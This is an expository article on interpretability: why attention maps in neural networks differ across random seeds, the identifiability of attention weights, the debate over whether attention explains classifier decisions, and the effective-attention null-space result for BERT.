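# How learned attention maps differ between random seeds, and what this means for interpreting them

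## Attention maps, random seeds and identifiability

Attention is an operation in neural networks that computes a new representation of each part of an input as a weighted average of information from all the parts. It is the core of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-style language models, and is also used in networks for proteins, gene measurements and time series. The weights form a matrix called the attention map. Each row contains non-negative numbers that add up to one and show how much one position in the input draws on each position. People study these maps to learn why a network gave its answer, or which parts of a protein or a cell affect each other. But training involves chance, so retraining the same network on the same data with a different random seed may produce a network that predicts equally well but has a different attention map.

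### From scores to an attention map

A transformer for text first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. One attention unit, or head, then works as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe:

1. The head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices. This gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
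2. For every pair of positions it computes a score, the dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. Most implementations also divide by the square root of the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores moderate.
3. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. The matrix $A$ is the attention map.
4. The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which one more learned matrix converts back to the format of the original vectors.

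If a row has scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be 6.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 14.2. In GPT-style models, a mask also sets the weights of later positions to zero, because the model has to predict them.

A layer contains several heads, which run in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and produces its own attention map, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. Layers run one after another, and GPT-3 has 96 of them. The standard version of BERT, an older language model that comes up often in this literature, has 144 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence.

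Attention maps attracted people who wanted explanations because attention weights link one token to another explicitly. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, contrast this with older recurrent networks, whose internal states were opaque. Early studies found heads in BERT that connected "baked" to "cake", or "her" to "lawyer". Elhage and colleagues describe heads as moving information between tokens. On that description, the map shows where the information comes from but not what it is, which depends on the value and output matrices. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "cake" also contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position may not be a large weight on the word itself.

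### What a random seed controls

A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) explains that the seed determines where the search for good weights begins. It may also determine the order of the training examples and which units dropout randomly switches off during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) add random alterations of the training images to the list. They also identify a source of variation that the seed does not control, fast low-level routines on graphics processors, whose results differ very slightly from run to run. The only way to remove that variation is to turn it off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

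A very small change to the initial weights is enough to make training produce a network that gives different predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, then repeated the training after changing one first-layer weight by a single bit. After three passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, the original network had reached 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%. When they trained 100 networks and let all sources of randomness vary, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points, yet pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of the test images on average. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports similar sensitivity in short trainings, where slightly changing one initial weight led to disagreement on 7.0 to 7.5%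 of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds.

How much fixing the seed reduces variation between training runs depends on the setting. In Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, processor variation alone produced nearly the full spread. But *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, found that 24 retrainings from one seed varied about a tenth as much as retrainings from different seeds, with standard deviations of 0.047 and 0.438 in a common score of image quality.

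Language models, too, end up with nearly equal averages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of test tasks for three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the prediction error of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across seeds, and varying only the initial weights or only the data order produced almost as much variation. Similar averages can hide considerable differences between copies, though. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five seeds. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the copies grew less alike even as each one kept improving. Copies of the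 larger models later became more alike again, but those of the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started.

Equally accurate models can have different attention maps because training adjusts the weights only to improve the outputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the same source. This is normal when a model has more weights than training examples, and the seed helps determine which predictor training returns. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Suraj Srinivas explains why this matters for interpretation. Researchers train a model on its outputs but then interpret its internals, which can differ even between models with the same outputs.

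### Identifiability

Suppose there are two unknown numbers, $a$ and $b$, and one can observe only their product, $ab = 6$. The pair could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, or −4 and −1.5. A million more observations would all give 6 and leave $a$ as uncertain as before. Statisticians say that $a$ and $b$ are not identifiable from the product. (Some facts about them are: neither is zero, and they have the same sign.)

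*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition that covers this case and most others. Let $S$ be a possible state of affairs, $\lambda(S)$ what we observe in it, and $\theta(S)$ what we want to know. Then $\theta$ is identifiable from $\lambda$ if $\lambda(S) = \lambda(S')$ always implies $\theta(S) = \theta(S')$. That is, any two possibilities that produce the same observations must also agree on the quantity of interest. Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends on what we observe and which possibilities we allow. For example, if we know that $a$ and $b$ are equal and positive, then $a$ becomes identifiable and equals $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45.

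The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 to discuss limits on inference that remain even with infinitely many observations. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) deals with quantities that are identifiable under the classical definition but still cannot be determined from observed data.

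Attention scores don't determine the query and key matrices, just as $ab = 6$ doesn't determine $a$ and $b$. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shrinks a head until each token is one number and the query and key matrices are one number each. The scores then depend on these two learned numbers only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. Full-sized matrices have many more such symmetries. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0.

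The toy problem also shows how a seed affects the solution by setting the starting point. Suppose we minimise $(ab - 6)^2$ by gradient descent, the usual method of changing weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the steps are small enough, $a^2 - b^2$ stays nearly constant. A search that starts from $a = 1, b = 1$ therefore ends with both at about 2.45, while one that starts from $a = 3, b = 1$ ends near $a = 3.35, b = 1.79$. Both solutions have zero error because the data determine only the product $ab$, so the starting point determines which solution the search finds.

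### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Anyone who wants to rely on a learned matrix can ask three different things about it:

- Do retrained copies agree on the matrix? One finds out by training several copies.
- Does the head's output, or the model's whole input-output function, fix the matrix? This is a mathematical question about one trained network: could a different matrix have done the same job?
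- Do the data fix the interaction in the world that the matrix supposedly describes? The answer depends on what the researchers measured and what they are willing to assume.

Copies can agree on something that the data do not determine. In the toy problem, every run that starts from $a = b = 1$ gets 2.45 for both numbers, even if the true values are 2 and 3. D'Amour and colleagues give a more realistic example, a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ days and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days. In their simulation, two parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of $D$ determined which kind of forecast the fit produced. If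 every run had started from the same $D$, the runs would have agreed for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Agreement from widely scattered starting points is better evidence. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) uses it as a test, and concludes only that consistent results across random restarts suggest that finite, noisy data suffice to recover the parameters. That caution seems right, because the agreement can come from the training rule instead of the data. If the toy problem includes a small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$, every search with positive starting values ends near $a = b = 2.45$.

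Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that the output determines the attention matrix. In the worked row above, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave an output of 14.2, but the weights 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14 give the same output. Even if a hundred copies of the model all learned the first set of weights, the second would still work. The freedom to choose different weights grows once an input has more positions than a value vector has entries. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a related ambiguity within a single trained network. They exhaustively searched for explanations of a small network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a given subnetwork could be interpreted in several incompatible ways.

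Copies of a model can also disagree when the function does fix the parameters. For example, if a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, its function fixes both coefficients, since its output at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ is $w_1$, and $w_2$ can be found the same way. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the training data, the coefficients 4 and 2 predict exactly as well as 1 and 5. Only inputs outside the support, the region that the observed data occupy, could distinguish them. Genetic data come close to this case because some variants almost always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different variants to represent each such group. The predictors were about equally accurate on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people outside that population.

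Finally, the data may determine an interaction that the individual attention matrices do not reveal. Suppose an experiment has established that one variable raises another by 0.6. A network with two heads can split that effect between them as 0.6 and 0, or as 0.3 and 0.3. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers on artificial sequences with a known correct computation, and finds that the computation constrains only the sum over heads. Two copies of a network can therefore divide the same effect differently among their heads.

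Copies of a model trained from different seeds need not differ wherever they can. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted short programs from small transformers that they had trained on tasks such as sorting and copying. Different seeds could lead to different programs, but the programs were often similar. One therefore has to measure how much of the possible variation actually occurs in training.

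### Two uses of a map

People use attention maps to explain one trained model or to discover something about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made this distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what this particular model responded to. The version of the method that credits only features the model uses gave more useful advice, because changing its top-ranked features lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. Their other example, from cancer research, used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the version that spreads credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40. The model in this case was only a tool for studying the biology,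 and Chen and colleagues remark that many models may represent the same biology equally well. The distinction is still in use. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that methods meant to explain a particular model routinely query it on combinations of features that never occur in practice.

Seed variability is a more direct problem for discovery. The bank used one network, and an explanation of that network can still be correct even if a retrained copy has a different map. But the genes relevant to the leukaemia are the same whichever seed the laboratory picked. If one copy's matrix links gene A to the drug response and another's links gene B instead, at least one matrix is incomplete or wrong, and equal accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

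When explaining a single model, a more pressing worry than variation between seeds is whether the model's function determines its attention matrix at all. Seeds still matter if the model is retrained. A bank that retrains its model every month might give the same applicant a different reason for its decision each time. Seeds also matter for claims about how GPT-style models work in general, because one trained copy is only one sample from that family. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that choices such as the optimiser, the rule for updating weights, can have little effect on a model's performance but a large effect on whether its heads reappear in another copy.

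## Text classifiers retrained from different seeds

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention maps explain the decisions of text classifiers, and random seeds soon became part of the argument. Most of the classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each position. A single attention unit combines these vectors, and a final layer turns the result into a prediction, such as the probability that a film review is positive. The attention map of such a network has only one row, with one weight per word. Researchers usually displayed it by colouring the words, and readers could easily take the darkest ones as the reason for the decision.

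### The search for alternative weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this reading is right, attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of word importance using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the LSTM's attention weights had a correlation of 0.37 with a measure based on gradients, which show how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each word's input. Their correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient measure was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's correlation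 was lower because its vector for each word also contains information from the other words.

To find out whether different weights change the output, they first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, which often made little difference. They then searched for the most different weights they could find. Let $\hat\alpha$ be the weights that the trained network gives to a text $x$, and let $\hat y(x,\alpha)$ be its output when one replaces those weights by $\alpha$ and leaves everything else alone. The search looks for $k$ alternatives that solve

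$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} \ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}]$$

subject to $\mathrm{TVD}[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)] \le \epsilon$ for every $i$. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For classification Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, so the probability of a class could move by at most one percentage point.

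JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the relative entropy, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, and compares each of two distributions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}[p,q] = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,m] + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,m].$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when the weight falls on entirely different words in each. It is 0.37 between weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two words and the same weights swapped. Between weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on three words and weights of 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14, it is only about 0.01.

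For many texts, the search found alternatives close to the maximum. In one negative review, the trained network's attention was concentrated on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that concentrated on "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both sets of weights. The main exception was the Diabetes task, in which the network predicts from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has a diabetes code on file. When it predicted diabetes, moving the attention usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

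Alternatives are unsurprising because an average IMDB review has 179 words, which gives the search 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to preserve. For long inputs, many maps provably give exactly the same output. Jain and Wallace mentioned two limits of their experiment. The trained attention unit might hardly ever produce the weights that the search found, and a decision might have several good explanations at once.

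### How much variation is normal

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the first of these limits. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and had run a separate search for every text. They had not produced a network that gives such weights across a whole dataset. They also had not measured how much retraining the network without an adversary changes the weights.

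Before measuring this, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the classifiers needed learned attention. They trained a variant that gives every word the same weight and compared F1 scores. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.) On Diabetes, learned attention scored 0.775 and equal weights 0.706. On AgNews, where the model separates world news from business news, the scores were 0.964 and 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AgNews and another news task from the later tests, arguing that attention can't explain much if the model doesn't need it. They kept SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case. Learned attention scored 0.831 there and equal weights 0.822.

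Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM from eight random seeds. The attention maps were surprisingly similar across seeds on SST, but they varied almost arbitrarily on Diabetes summaries in the negative class (those without a diabetes code). Jain and Wallace had found some of their most extreme alternative attention maps for this same class. That result is less impressive given that ordinary retraining also changes the attention a lot.

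Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to be adversaries. For each text, the new network $a$ had to minimise

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b],$$

that is, to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while moving its attention away from $b$'s. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. This worked, up to a point. On Diabetes an adversary with an average divergence of 0.41 matched the original F1 of 0.775, but at 0.65 the score had fallen to 0.690. So networks with quite different maps and equally good predictions do exist, though they are less extreme than the search on single texts suggested.

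SST is unusual because classifiers retrained from different seeds produce similar attention maps, yet a model trained adversarially to produce different maps reached a divergence of 0.51 with an F1 of 0.823, and a model with equal attention weights scores about as well. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't mean that the task needs these particular weights.

A last test asked whether the weights are of any use outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere. The F1 scores were:

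| Weights used by the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped more than weights the simpler model learned itself, and the adversary's weights were mostly harmful. The exception was Anemia, another task on hospital records, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original map. This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but weaker evidence about how the LSTM reached a particular decision, because a word can be informative in general without having had much effect on that decision.

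### Ten seeds and two architectures

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) studied the effect of the seed itself in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. (This is Rishabh Jain, not the Sarthak Jain of the earlier paper.) They used mostly the same datasets and trained both LSTMs and convolutional networks (CNNs), which process short runs of neighbouring words. They trained each model ten times with identical settings but a different seed each time.

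For every test text, they compared the attention weights of pairs of copies in two ways. Relative entropy, defined above, uses all the weights. The Jaccard distance uses only the 20% of words with the highest weights in each map. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of top words, the distance is $1 - |A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. In a 20-word sentence, each set has four words. If the sets share two words, they contain six different words between them, and the distance is 67%.

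On average, 40 to 60% of the most important units differed from one seed to another. Two random choices of 20% of the words would differ in about 80% of their words, so the copies agreed much more than they would by chance. In one example, two CNNs classified the same sentence correctly and with high confidence while attending to entirely different words. As in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, the differences were largest on Diabetes and small on SST. They were also somewhat larger for LSTMs than for CNNs. Runs with 100 seeds on three of the datasets showed the same pattern.

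Madhyastha and Jain also computed gradients and LIME explanations, and both varied with the seed in much the same way as attention. LIME changes the words of a text, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The instability therefore can't all be attributed to a defect of attention, and the copies may really respond to different words.

They were not quite equally accurate, though. The CNNs' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points on average, and 2.26 on Diabetes, so some of their disagreement may be between better and worse models.

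### Averaging the weights during training

Madhyastha and Jain's remedy was a form of stochastic weight averaging, which replaces a network's weights by their average over many steps of a single training run. (These are all the learned numbers in the network, not the attention weights.) The original method starts averaging late, when training has nearly settled. Their "aggressive" version starts at once and updates the average after every batch of examples:

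$$\bar W \leftarrow \bar W + \frac{W - \bar W}{t+1},$$

where $W$ is the current set of weights and $t$ counts the updates so far. After each pass through the data, the network continues from $\bar W$ instead of $W$. This repeatedly pulls it back from wherever the latest batches have taken it. A variant updates the average only when the latest step was larger than the recent steps have been. Neither version combines separately trained networks, and averaging the attention maps of several models is a different technique.

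The paper's headline result is a 72% reduction in the spread of accuracy between seeds. For the CNNs on Diabetes, for example, the standard deviation fell by 89%, from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%. On most other datasets, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

Attention also became more stable, but the evidence is less complete. In one comparison, the average relative entropy between the copies' attention maps fell by about 60%. Gradient and LIME explanations also became more consistent. A smaller divergence doesn't prove that the explanations are better, because copies that gave every word the same weight would have identical attention maps without showing which words mattered.

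Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, tried to stabilise a model's attention weights directly by training replacement weights under three conditions: the predictions must stay close to the original ones, the top-ranked words must stay largely the same, and small changes to the new weights must not change the prediction much. They found that the replacement weights varied less between seeds, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the third condition requires many slightly different maps to give nearly the same output, and Jain and Wallace had counted this kind of insensitivity, on a larger scale, as evidence against reading attention as an explanation.

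Guiding attention towards sensible words doesn't reliably help either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports training four language models to attend to rationales, the words that justify a label. The training did not guarantee more consistent predictions between seeds, and it improved average performance in only six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the model.

### Fine-tuned transformers

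Later studies used transformers instead of LSTMs, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of attention weights. LRP distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, over the input words. It always gives the same result for the same network and text, so any variation between copies of a network must come from training.

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) describes 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, trained to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The correlations between the copies' explanations were only about 0.15 for one short news text and 0.39 for another. They changed little when the comparison was restricted to 100 copies whose accuracies did not differ significantly. A simple statistical model with 19 hand-picked features, such as the share of adjectives, always gives the same explanation because its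 training has a unique solution, but its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 93 to 97% for the CamemBERT copies.

Those copies started from the same pretrained network. The seed affected only the final classification layers, the order of the texts and dropout. Retraining from scratch might well produce larger differences. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these sources of randomness in smaller networks for tables and images, with 100 networks for each source. They compared the features that four explanation methods ranked highest, using only pairs of networks that predicted the same class. Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap in top-ranked features more than changing the data order or dropout on the tables. The sources differed less on images.

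The stability of the explanations depends heavily on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) constructed ten-word sentences containing either "John" or "James" and trained transformers to tell them apart. Across 100 copies with perfect accuracy, the explanations were almost identical and pointed to the name. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The copies still classified perfectly, but stability for that class fell to around 0.7. The negative Diabetes summaries may be a natural example of this effect. With real texts, explanations were more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and number theory, where the vocabulary differs sharply, than for separating news from opinion.

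The 0.7 comes from a measure that Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) recommend for such studies in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. It correlates each copy's explanation with the average explanation of all the other copies, then averages these correlations. This gives higher numbers than comparing copies in pairs. If every explanation is a common pattern plus independent noise, and two copies correlate at $r$, then one copy and the average of many others correlate at about $\sqrt r$. The 0.15 and 0.39 from the earlier study would become roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

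*Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare 100 CamemBERT copies with 42 human readers, who highlighted the words behind their judgements of ten texts. The copies scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on news and between 0.4 and 0.5 on opinion pieces. They agreed least on the single most important word, which is a problem because a person looking at a coloured text is likely to notice that word. The human readers also varied, but they agreed more than the copies did about the most important word.

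The choice of explanation method also affects such results. The 2026 position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that, on chest X-rays, InceptionV3 was the most stable of three networks under one method, while DenseNet201 was the most stable under another. We therefore can't assume that a stability score obtained with LRP also holds for attention maps.

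### Does disagreement discredit an explanation of one model?

Madhyastha and Jain claim that if a model does well at a task, the factors behind a particular decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. There is some reason to expect this, since all the copies learned from the same texts and give the same answer, and whatever makes a review negative is in the review itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the further concern that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models.

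Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "waste", and either word would be enough to classify it. One copy of the classifier may have learned to rely on "dull" and another on "waste". If deleting "dull" changes the first copy's prediction but not the second's, the two copies need different explanations, and a method that gave the same one for both would be wrong about at least one of them. The human readers in the CamemBERT study also gave different reasons for the same judgement, which doesn't by itself show that any of them were mistaken about their own reasons.

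As with the bank and the leukaemia genes, much depends on whether the map is meant to explain one network or the task itself. Madhyastha and Jain are right about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of single-network explanations works only if each map correctly describes the network it came from, and comparing seeds can't establish that.

Other evidence on this premise is mixed. LIME uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so differences in its explanations between copies suggest that the copies respond to different words. But LIME also draws its altered texts at random, which can itself make the explanations differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that standard stability analyses often fail to separate such noise from differences between the trained models. LRP doesn't add this noise, but Apicella and colleagues caution that even clear differences in such explanations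 do not prove that two networks work by different mechanisms. Jain and Wallace's weak correlations are evidence against attention in particular. Within a single LSTM, the words with the largest weights were often not the words whose deletion mattered most, which would be a problem even if every seed gave the same map.

A more direct test is to check whether differences in attention correlate with other differences between the copies. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) proposes such a measure. For each text, one computes the distance between two models' attention weights and the distance between their explanations, then takes the rank correlation of these distances over many texts. If the distances are positively correlated for two copies, seed variability in attention probably reflects something real about the networks. Otherwise, it is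 more likely to be arbitrary.

For the negative Diabetes summaries, the placement of attention is probably arbitrary. Attention weights must add up to one, so they have to fall on some words even when the decision depends on a word being absent. Each retrained model can put them on different words without changing its prediction. In cases like this, disagreement between seeds is a good reason to distrust any single model's map too, because no set of highlighted words could show what was missing.

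## BERT on long inputs

BERT's heads, like the classifiers of hospital records, often put their weight on tokens that seem unrelated to the task. One such token is the separator, SEP, which marks the end of each text in BERT's input. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the attention maps for 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator. The separator usually occurs twice in a passage, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens.

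Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, in one head that linked direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also computed how much small changes in each attention weight affect BERT's error. From layer 5 on, changes in the weights on the separator hardly affected it. Since such large weights make so little difference, it is unclear how much of an attention map the output depends on.

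### The null-space theorem

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a head's output does not determine its attention map once the input is long enough. Let $d_s$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the number of entries in a value vector (the head dimension). The head multiplies its $d_s \times d_s$ attention map $A$ by the matrix of values and then by an output matrix $H$. Multiplying the values by $H$ first gives a single matrix $T$, so the output is $AT$. Row $j$ of $T$ is what the head would output if it put all its weight on token $j$. The proof shows in four steps that other maps give the same $AT$.

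1. **The rank of $T$.** The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that one can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Here $T = E W^V H$, where $E$ contains the vectors that enter the layer and $W^V$ turns them into values. A product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. $E$ has $d_s$ rows and $W^V$ has $d_v$ columns, so $\mathrm{rank}(T) \le \min(d_s, d_v)$.
2. **The null space.** A row vector $x$ is in the null space of $T$ if $xT = 0$. Adding such a vector to a row of $A$ leaves the output unchanged. The null space has dimension $d_s - \mathrm{rank}(T)$, which is at least $d_s - d_v$ when the input is longer than the head dimension.
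3. **Weights that sum to one.** The new row must still sum to one, so the entries of $x$ must sum to zero. This is one more linear condition. We can include it by adding a column of ones to $T$, which raises the rank by at most one. At least $d_s - d_v - 1$ dimensions remain, so there are permissible directions whenever $d_s > d_v + 1$.
4. **Positive weights.** The softmax function makes every weight $a_i$ greater than zero, so there is always room for a small step. The row $a + \lambda x$ has no negative entries as long as $\lambda$ is at most the smallest value of $a_i/|x_i|$ among the negative entries of $x$. That limit is above zero, so infinitely many maps give the same output.

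Later layers receive only the head's output, so the final prediction stays the same too. In the standard BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so each row of a map can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output for an input of 128 tokens, and in at least 447 for 512 tokens.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose an input has three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8, which is also 1. The two sets of weights differ by 0.2 times the vector (1, −2, 1). The entries of this vector sum to zero, and its dot product with the values is also zero (0 − 2 + 2 = 0).

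All the alternatives have the form $(0.2+t,\ 0.6-2t,\ 0.2+t)$ with $t$ between −0.2 and 0.3, so the middle token could have almost all of the weight or almost none. A reader would probably conclude from the first map that the head attends mainly to the middle token, and from the second that it attends mainly to the outer two.

The theorem guarantees that alternative maps exist, but they may all be very close to the original. If the weights on the values 0, 1 and 2 are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the first weight can only range from 0.97 to 0.985, because no mixture of 1 and 2 can replace 0. A head that puts 98% of its weight on the middle token, however, could have put almost all of it on the outer two, because 1 is the average of 0 and 2.

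### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed to split each row of the map into a part inside the null space of $T$ and a part perpendicular to it. The first part contributes nothing to the output. They called the second part effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\text{null space}}(A), \qquad A^{\perp}T = AT.$$

In the example, the null space contains every vector whose product with the values (0, 1, 2) is zero. The effective attention must therefore be a multiple of (0, 1, 2). For the first map, it is

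$$\frac{0\cdot 0.2 + 1\cdot 0.6 + 2\cdot 0.2}{0^2+1^2+2^2}\,(0,1,2) = \tfrac15\,(0,1,2) = (0,\ 0.2,\ 0.4).$$

The second map has the same effective attention. The effective weights still give an output of 1 but add up to 0.6, so they are not a probability distribution. In other cases some weights are negative. This happens because the definition uses the null space from step 2, without the condition on the sum. Brunner and colleagues preferred that version because it exactly separates what affects the output from what does not.

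Sun and Marasović (2021) explain in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* how to compute effective attention for a real head. They apply a singular value decomposition to the value matrix, which gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value. The directions whose singular value is zero span the null space. They then subtract from each row of the attention matrix its projection onto that space. This is slow because BERT needs 144 decompositions for every text.

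All attention maps that produce the same head output have the same effective attention. Of all the weights that produce that output, effective attention has the smallest sum of squares. But it doesn't describe what the head computed from its queries and keys. In the three-token example, every row of effective attention is a multiple of (0, 1, 2), whatever the scores were.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) uses a simpler method, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. The two maps in the example become (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). This also removes the weight on the first token, which contributes nothing, but the two maps still differ even though they produce the same output.

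### The separator in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used. For inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, the two were identical, with a correlation of 1. Above that length, the correlation fell as the passages got longer, as expected if a growing share of each map lies in the null space.

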